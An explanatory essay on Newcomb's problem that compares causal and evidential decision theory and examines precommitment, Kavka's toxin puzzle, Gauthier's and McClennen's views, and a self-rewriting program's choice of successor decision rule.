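# Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory: precommitment, predictions fixed in the past, and learning

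## What is Newcomb's problem, and why does causal decision theory take both boxes?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. A predictor with a good record examined her beforehand. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would two-box. She knows all of this except what it predicted.

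Two ways of reasoning that both seem sensible give opposite answers. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque one. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act whose performance would lead one to expect the best outcome. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it.

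The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which began the published debate. Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers in the sequel, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine writers would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed ways to cheat or said the situation was impossible.

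In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes that philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus. He argues for taking both boxes in any version that someone could stage today.

### The order of events

Much of the later argument depends on what happens before what. Following Neal's description, with one earlier step added, the timeline runs like this:

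1. The agent's character forms: her beliefs, her habits of thought, her way of making decisions.
2. The predictor examines her, and perhaps looks into her history as well.
3. The predictor makes its forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can change the contents after that.
4. The agent deliberates for as long as she likes, and chooses.

The predictor is part of the ordinary physical world and cannot see the future. The agent may have had an opinion about the problem when she walked in, but she is free to change her mind. Neal considers it crucial that she has ample time to think after the box is closed. Any thinking she does before then might influence the prediction, in which case the two theories need not conflict.

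The prediction and the choice are correlated because the agent's character influences both what the predictor finds when it examines her and what she later chooses. Her choice does not affect what is in the boxes.

The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that its prediction is right, which is assumed to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Otherwise, in a population of almost all two-boxers, a predictor could always predict two-boxing and be right almost every time without any skill. R must also hold for this particular agent, given everything she knows about herself. If she knew a fact that revealed the prediction, her choice would give her no further evidence about what is in the box, and most evidential decision theorists would agree with causal decision theorists that she should take both boxes. To simplify the problem, Neal also assumes that she cares only about money,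 values every dollar equally, and faces the problem once.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### What each theory computes

An evidential decision theorist asks, for each act, how much money she should expect on the supposition that she performs it. If she one-boxes, the predictor probably foresaw that, with probability R. If she two-boxes, it probably foresaw that instead. So:

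Value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = R × 1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9, the expected payoffs are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, so EDT favours one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is very slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the opaque box can hold a thousand times what the transparent one holds. If it could hold only ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.55.

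Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, even though the evidential value at that accuracy is 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one. The two theories disagree even when the predictor is not nearly perfect, and 90% is a common accuracy in the literature.

A causal decision theorist begins from a different quantity. Let p be her credence, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, that the opaque box is full. Neither act can fill it or empty it, so she uses the same p for both:

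Value of one-boxing = p × 1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every p. If she is 90% sure the million is there (p = 0.9), two-boxing has an expected payoff of 901,000 and one-boxing has 900,000. She doesn't need to know p to choose, and R does not appear in the formulas.

A causal decision theorist still takes the predictor's record into account. Suppose she knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor's reliability, R, is 0.9. Then she should set p, her probability that the opaque box is full, at 0.1. This makes the causal value of two-boxing $101,000, the same as its evidential value. The two theories disagree about the value of one-boxing. Its evidential value is $900,000, because if she one-boxes, the opaque box is probably full. Its causal value is $100,000, because if she had left the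 transparent box behind, she would have had the same opaque box, which is probably empty, and $1,000 less.

### Why the credence does not move with the act

The causal calculation depends on holding p fixed. Robert Stalnaker gave a reason for doing so in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which he wrote in May 1972, shortly after Nozick's paper appeared. He proposed weighting each possible outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen", instead of the usual conditional probability of the outcome given the act. An act can raise the probability of a happy state merely by being a sign of it, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would see that as a reason to act. Someone who acts for that reason changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

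The agent's act has no influence on what is in the opaque box, so the probability that the box would be full if she took only that box is the probability p that it is already full. The same holds for taking both boxes, so the weight is p in each case. Stalnaker drew a consequence that sounds odd at first. After rationally taking both boxes, the agent should be willing to bet that she has missed the million, but if she had taken one, she should have bet that she had won it. By choosing differently, she could have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

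Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they distinguished two quantities that earlier writers had conflated. An act's *value*, computed with conditional probabilities, measures how welcome news of the act would be, while its *utility*, computed with probabilities of conditionals, measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They held that a rational agent maximises utility.

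There is a technical snag. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities of "if I tossed it, heads" and "if I tossed it, tails" need not add up to one. David Lewis's version of the theory avoids conditionals of this kind. In 1981 he defined a dependency hypothesis as a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She spreads her credence over these hypotheses, K₁, K₂ and so on, and the expected utility of an act A is

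EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Under one, the agent gets $1,000,000 if she takes only the opaque box and $1,001,000 if she takes both. Under the other, she gets nothing if she takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if she takes both. Each hypothesis is weighted by P(Kᵢ), her unconditional credence in it, which she does not revise when she supposes that she will act one way or the other. Lewis called this feature essential. Which hypothesis is true is by definition outside her present control, so a formula that let her credence vary with the act would treat the act as influencing something it does not influence. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis described the noncausal alternative as an irrational policy of "managing the news". He also granted that many philosophers understand the issues very well and disagree with him.

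Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave evidential decision theory its best-known form, saw no practical difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news" (quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists further attractions of the evidential theory. Conditional probability is a clear notion with a short definition, whereas philosophers have argued about causation for centuries, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word from philosophy. Causal decision theorists must also accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act she finds less desirable, in the sense of being worse news, than another she could have chosen.

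### Dominance, and when one may use it

One act dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the payoff table above, so causal decision theory recommends two-boxing whatever the value of p.

But dominance reasoning can go wrong in a well-known way. A student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as if it didn't depend on whether she studies. Everyone in this debate accepts that dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts. According to Schwarz, the whole dispute is about what "independent" means. If it means that the act has no influence on the state, then the contents of the box are independent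 of the choice, and dominance supports taking both boxes. If it means that the act leaves the probability of the state unchanged, then the contents are not independent, and the two-boxer seems to make the student's mistake.

The dominance disappears if we redraw the table with the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first state and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, so neither act dominates. These states are probabilistically independent of the acts, since R, the probability that the predictor is right, is the same for both acts. A causal decision theorist will object that the states are not causally independent of the acts, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. The redrawn table replaces the contents of the box, which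 the agent cannot affect, with the accuracy of the prediction, which she can.

Schwarz argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore already knows the advice, and it is hard to see why she should need an actual friend to follow it. Schwarz also describes a variant in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. An evidential decision theorist should pay to avoid this free information. If she refuses, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and in that case the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. At 95% accuracy, she expects £51,000 if she refuses and £850,000 if she pays and then takes only the opaque box.

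None of this moves a convinced one-boxer, who can point out that one-boxers do in fact go home richer.

### Signs and causes

One event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss does not affect the second. Most of the time, an act that is good evidence for an outcome also helps cause it, as studying helps a student pass, and then evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice. They disagree when an act is a symptom of something good or bad that it does not cause.

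In Gardner's column, Nozick described a man who knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is the father, the son will die of it too. The gene that causes the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the grounds that choosing scholarship would be a sign that he carries the gene. Who his father is was settled long ago, and the son's choice changes only what he and others should believe about it.

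Schwarz gives a numerical example that has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but doesn't involve money. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the false hypothesis that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone who believes this assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer, and thinks her probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2, so on the evidential calculation she should abstain, even though she is certain that abstaining will not protect her. On the causal calculation, smoking is better by exactly 1, however likely she thinks it is that she has the gene.

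It is less clear whether such cases settle Newcomb's problem. A clear case can resemble an unclear one without settling it, because whatever makes the second case unclear may also change the right answer. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, thought anyone who offers a parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem feels harder. One-boxers owe the same explanation when they say the problem is no different from one in which the human moves first and in the open.

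### Acts and policies

The predictor can examine what kind of chooser the agent is, but not her choice, which she has not made yet. It therefore helps to distinguish her act from her policy. An act is what she does once, at the end of the timeline, when she takes either one box or both. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation.

An example of Neal's shows how much a person's policy and her act can differ as evidence. Half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a random device whose result the predictor cannot foresee. A predictor that tells the groups apart perfectly, and predicts the likelier act for each, will be right 80% of the time. A participant who knows she belongs to the first group can deduce that the predictor expected her to one-box and that the box is full, whichever way her random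 draw comes out. Since her policy is already excellent evidence about the money, and her act adds none once she knows the policy, the evidential argument for leaving the $1,000 behind no longer applies.

Nozick avoided this complication by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. Neal reports another rule, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which a predictor that expects someone to one-box with probability p fills the box with probability p. Under Aaronson's rule, EDT leads to always one-boxing and CDT to always two-boxing, so the original conflict remains.

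The same distinction lets a causal decision theorist agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box if she does so before the predictor examines her, because the disposition can still cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She can also hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that one-boxing itself remains irrational when the time comes to choose.

Some of Gardner's correspondents said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, and would take both if it had made the forecast earlier. A few hoped to settle on one box and then switch at the last minute, but Nozick remarked that this underestimates the predictor. The correspondents' concern with timing suggests that a causal decision theorist could come to take one box without giving up her theory, by committing herself beforehand,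 while her commitment can still affect what the predictor does. Experience might also lead an agent to take one box. Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it happens only once, but an agent that met it repeatedly and recorded what each act paid would find that one-boxing was usually followed by a million dollars and two-boxing by a thousand. Such an agent might come to take one box without reasoning about causes at all.

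## When does a causal decision theorist commit in advance to taking one box?

A causal decision theorist will pay a large sum to make sure that she takes one box, if she can commit herself before the predictor examines her. She always picks the act with the best effects, and committing herself before the examination affects what goes into the opaque box. After the examination, nothing she does can affect its contents, so if she hasn't committed herself, she takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

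### What binding is worth

Suppose that on the morning of the examination someone offers the causal decision theorist a lock that will keep her from reaching the transparent box. She can use it to bind herself to one-boxing, which means acting now to fix what she will do later, or she can leave her choice open.

If she stays free, she will still be a causal decision theorist when she reaches the boxes, so she will take both. She can foresee this, and the predictor can foresee it with accuracy R. At R = 0.9 there is a 0.1 chance that it mistakes her for a one-boxer and fills the opaque box:

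Value of staying free = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

If she binds herself, she will leave the $1,000 behind, and there is a 0.9 chance that the predictor foresees that:

Value of binding = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

Binding is worth 799,000 more, so she should pay up to $799,000 for the lock. At exactly that price she expects 101,000 either way.

Evidential decision theory gives the same figures for the choice between the boxes, but here she reaches them by causal reasoning, because the predictor examines her after she has or hasn't bound herself, and what the predictor finds depends on whether she has. In Stalnaker's terms, the conditional "if I bound myself, the box would be full" has probability 0.9, and "if I stayed free, the box would be full" has probability 0.1. Once she is at the boxes, "if I took one box, the box would be full" and "if I took both, the box would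 be full" have the same probability.

For any accuracy R, the gain from binding is

(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The lock has positive value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, the threshold above which an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Even at R = 0.6, it is worth $199,000.

One-boxers and two-boxers both accept this result. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so. Yudkowsky, who argues for one-boxing, writes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that someone who precommits before the examination is "directly causing box B to be filled" (box B is the opaque one). He adds that an agent with free access to its own source code can precommit easily.

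### When binding pays

A causal decision theorist has reason to commit in advance to taking one box only if her commitment can causally affect the prediction. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides the problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has gathered the information it will use. That moment may come well before the prediction itself, and a commitment made in between is too late. Even an early commitment doesn't help if the predictor relies only on facts the commitment can't change, such as her age, school grades and place of birth. She would then give up $1,000 without affecting the prediction.

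The value of binding also depends on how reliable the lock is. Suppose it works with probability q, that she takes both boxes if it fails, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time about whichever act she performs. Her expected payoff in dollars if she binds herself is then q × 900,000 + (1 − q) × 101,000. A lock that works half the time still raises her expected payoff by $399,500 over not binding, so a weak commitment is worth buying, but at a lower price than a reliable one.

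Finally, she must know in time that the problem is coming, or at least think it likely enough. If she gives it one chance in a thousand, a lock that does nothing in other situations is worth $799 to her. It is harder to say whether she should become a one-boxer just in case, with no particular reason to expect Newcomb's problem. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and tests it with a case he names Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it concluded that she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon makes no mistakes, someone disposed to two-box in the original problem leaves with $1,001,000, and someone disposed to one-box in it leaves with $1,000.

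If the predictor and the demon are each right 90% of the time, a one-boxing disposition gains 799,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses 800,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. Binding herself in advance therefore pays only if the agent thinks she is more likely to face the original problem. Schwarz sees no way to tell which is more likely without more information about the world. A reader of his post replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. That may well be true, but an agent who accepts this claim about which situations people meet has the advance knowledge that the condition requires.

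### Extra options and willpower

So far, a lock has bound the agent. People more often commit themselves by making up their minds, which may not work the same way. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two senses of being able to bind oneself. One is having an extra option, an act available now that leads to the same outcome as following some plan would have. The other is having extra willpower, the capacity to form a plan and then invariably carry it out.

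Meacham makes the extra option precise with a decision tree, a diagram in which each act leads to the choices that follow it. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. At each point in the tree, Meacham adds a binding act for every such strategy, which takes the agent straight to the end point she would have reached by following the strategy from there. In Newcomb's problem, if she performs the binding act for one-boxing before the examination, she gets what a person who was going to one-box would get, so the opaque box is probably full. Meacham also allows partial binding acts, such as locking the transparent box, which settle what she does if a certain situation comes up and leave her other choices open.

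Meacham concludes that willpower does not help causal decision theorists, whereas the extra option does, because they can choose it on causal grounds at a time when it has good effects. Suppose a causal decision theorist can carry out any plan she makes. If she plans to do what causal decision theory recommends at each point, she will take both boxes, just as she would have without willpower. If she plans to take one box, she will have to choose an act that the theory rejects when she gets to the boxes, and she can't do that and remain a causal decision theorist.

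He grants in a footnote that one might instead describe an iron will as the power to perform an act of resolving that leads directly to the outcome. Willpower would then be another extra option. Whether human resolutions are like that depends partly on what an intention is.

### Can an intention do the work?

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, devised a case where the reward depends only on an intention. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind and not drink it.

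The midnight scan plays the role of the predictor's examination, and drinking the toxin corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. By the afternoon, though, you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill, so you can foresee tonight that you will have no reason to drink. Someone who plans to form the intention now and drop it after midnight does not intend to drink, and Kavka writes that she at most intends to intend.

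In the story, your son suggests that you sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a killer to enforce the plan. These are extra options in Meacham's sense, and they would work, so Kavka has the contract forbid them, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. You must form the intention to drink without such help, and he thinks you will find this impossible, or at least extremely difficult.

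Kavka explains this by saying that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not to drink it. We cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit us, since our evidence constrains our beliefs, and Kavka thinks our reasons for acting constrain our intentions in the same way. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner 2024) models the puzzle mathematically to find the best course of action, and concludes that this course is irrational and so of no use to a rational player.

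If Kavka is right, a causal decision theorist cannot get the million in Newcomb's problem merely by resolving, before the predictor examines her, to take one box. She knows that when the time comes she will see no reason to leave the $1,000. Unless something such as a lock will keep her from taking both boxes, her resolution will not be sincere, and a good predictor will probably notice.

### Gauthier and McClennen

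David Gauthier replied that it can be rational to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that someone who wants her life to go as well as possible will do better if she does not always decide by comparing how her possible actions would affect her life from now on. If she always deliberates that way, she cannot sincerely give assurances that she would be worse off for honouring, so she misses the benefits of giving them.

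MacIntosh (2022) sets out the principles behind this view. The correct way of deliberating is the one that makes an agent's life go best if she follows it, and it determines which intentions and actions are rational. An agent can rationally intend an action only if she can expect that performing it will be rational. Carrying out an intention is irrational if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never had it. Drinking the toxin passes this last test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Taking the money and leaving the vial is not part of the comparison, because someone who sincerely intends to drink has ruled that out.

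The same reasoning supports one-boxing for someone who resolved to do so before the examination. She expected 900,000 with the resolution and 101,000 without it, so keeping the resolution is rational by Gauthier's standard. According to *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Gauthier shares the view of a reader who had asked which decision would pay best at the time and came to think he should have asked which decision *theory* would pay best.

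Derek Parfit objected that a disposition can be worth acquiring and still be a bad guide to what to do now. In one of his examples (Parfit 2001), a man has made himself into someone who ignores threats, and this once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. If past benefits can justify acting on a disposition, he should keep the coconut and die, since without the disposition he would have died earlier. Parfit concedes that this view has some appeal when applied to promises. A causal decision theorist will see the same mistake in keeping a resolution to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Any benefit from the resolution came before the box was closed, and keeping to it now only costs her $1,000. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that the rationality of an intention carries over to the act. He argues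 that Gauthier's argument for this fails, as does another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

Edward McClennen reached a similar position to Gauthier's through the theory of plans. He contrasted two ways of handling a series of choices. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point, discards any plan she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would have chosen differently without a plan. Before the examination, the sophisticated chooser sees that she would abandon a plan to one-box, so she buys the lock if there is one and otherwise expects 101,000. The resolute chooser carries out the plan without a lock and expects 900,000.

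Gauthier and McClennen both offer a way for an agent to get the million through willpower, but they do so by changing the standard for the later act. Someone who takes one box because she resolved to, when taking both would have better effects, is no longer following causal decision theory at that moment. She may be right to give it up, but then Gauthier and McClennen have supplied an alternative to the theory. A causal decision theorist who wants to keep it still needs something other than resolve to bind her later choice.

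### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

Schwarz thinks that a causal decision theorist who binds herself in advance and later takes one box is not applying her theory when she takes it. Binding turns her future self into an automaton that executes a plan, so she makes no decision at the boxes.

This is right about the lock, but a penalty works differently. Suppose she signs a contract to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. When she reaches the boxes she is still free to choose, and causal decision theory recommends taking one, because taking the second would gain her $1,000 and cost her $2,000. She does decide to take one box, but the contract has changed the payoffs, so we can't infer from her choice what the theory recommends in the original problem.

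A definition in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) helps locate the disagreement. A causal model has an equation for each variable, showing how its causes determine it. To evaluate an act, a causal decision theorist deletes the act's equation, sets the act to each possible value in turn, and works out the effects. This same rule gives different results for two different choices. If she sets the variable for taking the boxes, the prediction stays the same and the theory recommends two-boxing. If we add an earlier variable for binding herself to take one box, with arrows to both the prediction and the later act, setting that variable changes the prediction and the theory recommends binding.

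For this reason many causal decision theorists regard the version with binding as a separate problem. Meacham, who is not defending the theory, agrees that adding binding acts produces "a different decision problem", since the agent now has options she lacked before. That leaves open whether it counts against the theory that an agent loses because she lacks those options. The LessWrong post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* describes a version in which entrants choose only before the boxes are filled. They submit a computer program that will choose for them, and a human reads the code before filling the boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that entrants should submit a program that takes one box. If the original problem were the same, it would be hard to explain why they have disagreed about it for so long.

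The opposite view is that the early choice was always part of Newcomb's problem. Burgess, who takes a moderate version of this view, holds that the evidence unequivocally supports two-boxing, but that a full solution must cover both stages and that anyone still in the first stage should commit to one-boxing.

Spohn (2012), an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, goes further in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* and argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He says the usual causal diagram includes the act of taking the boxes but omits the decision that causes it. If we include the decision, we must also say when it occurs. If it comes after the prediction, two-boxing is rational. If it comes before, it can cause both the prediction and the act without any influence running backwards in time, and deciding to one-box then has the best effects. He treats the toxin puzzle in the same way.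 You decide before midnight to drink, the scanner registers the decision, and you drink the next day without further thought.

Spohn's answer to Kavka depends on a strong notion of being decided, which includes refusing to reconsider. On his account, someone who envisages deciding again later has not yet decided. This fits Kavka's point that you don't intend to drink if you plan to change your mind. But his account does not show that a causal decision theorist can get into that state when she foresees that she would gain by reconsidering. If she can, her decision works like the lock, and the calculation at the start of this section applies to it. If she can't, she faces a second choice at the boxes and takes both.

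Spohn's account also requires the agent to decide before the predictor fills the boxes, but in the ordinary Newcomb story she may hear of them only afterward. He suggests that she may discover by deliberating that she was committed to taking one box all along, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that the suggestion conflicts with common sense, since a person can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion.

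### Predictors and lesions

Precommitment is also relevant to the two-boxers' comparison of Newcomb's problem with medical cases, such as the one in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the smoking lesion problem, the common cause is a lesion instead of a gene.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use precommitment to show that the two problems differ. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box and takes effect before the prediction. The other makes her refrain from smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would leap at the first and scorn the second, a point they credit to Burgess. In their version smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If c is her probability of dying of cancer, the two options come to:

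Value of binding herself not to smoke = (1 − c) × 1,000,000

Value of staying free = (1 − c) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The probability c is the same in both lines because the commitment does not affect the lesion. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to avoid this commitment, but up to $799,000 to make the commitment to one-box.

The smoking case differs from Newcomb's problem in more than timing. The lesion is already there when she makes the commitment and the prediction is not, but an earlier commitment would not help her either. Even if she had bound herself in childhood, before any lesion formed, she would have been no less likely to develop one, because in this story the lesion causes the love of smoking and refusing to smoke does not affect the lesion. A predictor who examines her, by contrast, does respond to what she is disposed to do. Spohn describes a variant in which the *desire* to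 smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. In that variant, getting rid of the desire early would protect her, and a causal decision theorist would pay to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one can consistently smoke and one-box, even without a precommitment. They argue that the prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that the lesion does not, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. A causal decision theorist can accept the contrast between the two commitments but reject that conclusion. For her, the difference between the predictor and the lesion matters only while the predictor can still learn something from her. If someone offers her the lock after the examination, it would cost her $1,000 without changing her chance of getting the million, so she will turn it down for the same reason that she turns down the commitment not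 to smoke.

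## What if the prediction was made before any commitment?

For a causal decision theorist, a lock bought after the examination only keeps her from taking $1,000. Her credence p that the opaque box is full is the same whether she binds herself or stays free, so she values binding at −$1,000 for every p and would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. The predictor's accuracy, R, makes no difference, whether it is right 60% of the time or has never made a mistake.

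By contrast, an evidential decision theorist would pay a large sum for the lock if she thought that she would otherwise take both boxes and that the predictor could foresee whether she would bind herself. Binding would then be a sign that the million is there. The choice whether to bind after an early prediction therefore has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and anyone persuaded by the causal argument for taking both boxes should find that argument equally persuasive against the lock.

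A causal decision theorist's opinion of the same lock can thus reverse within an hour. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a website Yudkowsky helped found, gives an example. Before the predictor arrives, the agent pays an assistant, perhaps as much as $100,000, to threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box. After the prediction, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for $100. She accepts, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, because she is still $900 better off. The offer has to be a surprise. If she had known beforehand that she could dismiss the assistant later, she and a good predictor would both have expected her to do so, and she would have had little reason to hire the assistant.

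Meacham describes a version in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. Even if she can commit to any plan from her first moment, she cannot influence the prediction, so as a causal decision theorist she takes both boxes and almost always gets only $1,000. The same would happen if the predictor relied on her DNA at birth. An evidential decision theorist takes one box and usually gets $1 million.

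Meacham also considers an agent who knows from the start what is in the boxes. An evidential decision theorist born knowing that the opaque box is empty takes both boxes and gets $1,000 as well. But she never expected one-boxing to make her rich, so Meacham does not think she has the same reason to regret her theory.

### The agent that can rewrite itself at seven o'clock

Birth is an awkward deadline to reason about because nobody deliberates before it. Yudkowsky's example instead uses a definite time in the life of a computer program. The program starts out following causal decision theory. At 7 a.m. it gains the ability to rewrite its own decision procedure, and it expects to face Newcomb's problem later that day. Which decision procedure should it adopt?

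The table compares three rules the program could give its successor, the agent that results from the rewriting. It shows the value of each rule as a causal decision theorist calculates it at seven, assuming the predictor is right 90% of the time. As before, p is the program's credence that a predictor which has already examined it has filled the box.

| Rule for the successor | Predictor examines it after seven | Predictor examined it before seven |
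|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | 101,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Always take one box | 900,000 | p × 1,000,000 |
| Take one box if the examination came after seven, otherwise both | 900,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |

The last rule is at least as good as either of the others in both columns. The program therefore turns itself into a one-boxer, unless the predictor got its information before seven, in which case it takes both boxes. The time of the forecast doesn't matter. If the predictor announces two forecasts at nine, the successor one-boxes on the forecast based on a scan at eight and two-boxes on the one based on a scan at six.

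The predictor may have known as much at six as at eight. Arbital stresses that the predictor may foresee the rewriting and expect to face exactly the same program at nine in both cases. The program treats the two cases differently only because, at seven, it could still affect the scan at eight.

The clause also covers copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the successor plays against a selfish copy of itself, it cooperates if the copy was made after seven and defects if the copy was made before, even though a copy made at six also gains the power to rewrite itself at seven and becomes an identical program.

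The literature calls this successor "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that any further programs the successor writes will keep the same cutoff time. At eight o'clock, the successor already one-boxes if someone examined it at half past seven, and it has no reason to change that. A causal decision theorist that could not rewrite itself until eight would use eight o'clock as its cutoff instead.

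The date therefore marks when the agent could first commit itself, which may be unrelated to anything the predictor did. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls the result a "crippled and inelegant form" of his own theory, under which an agent one-boxes regardless of when the prediction was made. A rule that looks odd can still be the one a causal decision theorist has most reason to write, but some of Yudkowsky's readers have doubted that this one is.

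### The predictor that looked at 6:59

Suppose the predictor examined the program at 6:59 and foresaw how it would rewrite itself a minute later. If the program includes the clause, its successor will take both boxes, so the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. If the program leaves the clause out, its successor will take one box, so the predictor has probably filled it. Why, then, would the program include a clause that is correlated with missing out on a million dollars?

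The doubters argue that it wouldn't. They say that at seven it is choosing between programs, not boxes, and should choose the program that will do best. A successor without the clause will do better against a predictor that saw the rewriting coming. In one version of the argument, an agent wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, hand over to a successor with the clause, or hand over to one without it. The successor without the clause will win more resources and make more paperclips, so an agent that picks the act with the best effects should apparently choose that successor.

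If the predictor looked at 6:59, the box is already full or empty at seven, and writing the clause causes a gain of $1,000 either way. Agents who leave the clause out usually end up richer, but to conclude that it should leave the clause out, the program would have to reason that the box is probably full because the predictor knew it would do so. That makes the probability of a past event depend on a present act, which a causal decision theorist refuses to do.

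A more general argument supports the same conclusion. Causal decision theory evaluates rewriting oneself in the same way as any other act. If the theory favoured dropping the clause at 7:00 for the sake of a prediction made at 6:59, it would favour taking one box at 7:01 for the same reason. The program would then have been a one-boxer all along, with nothing to rewrite.

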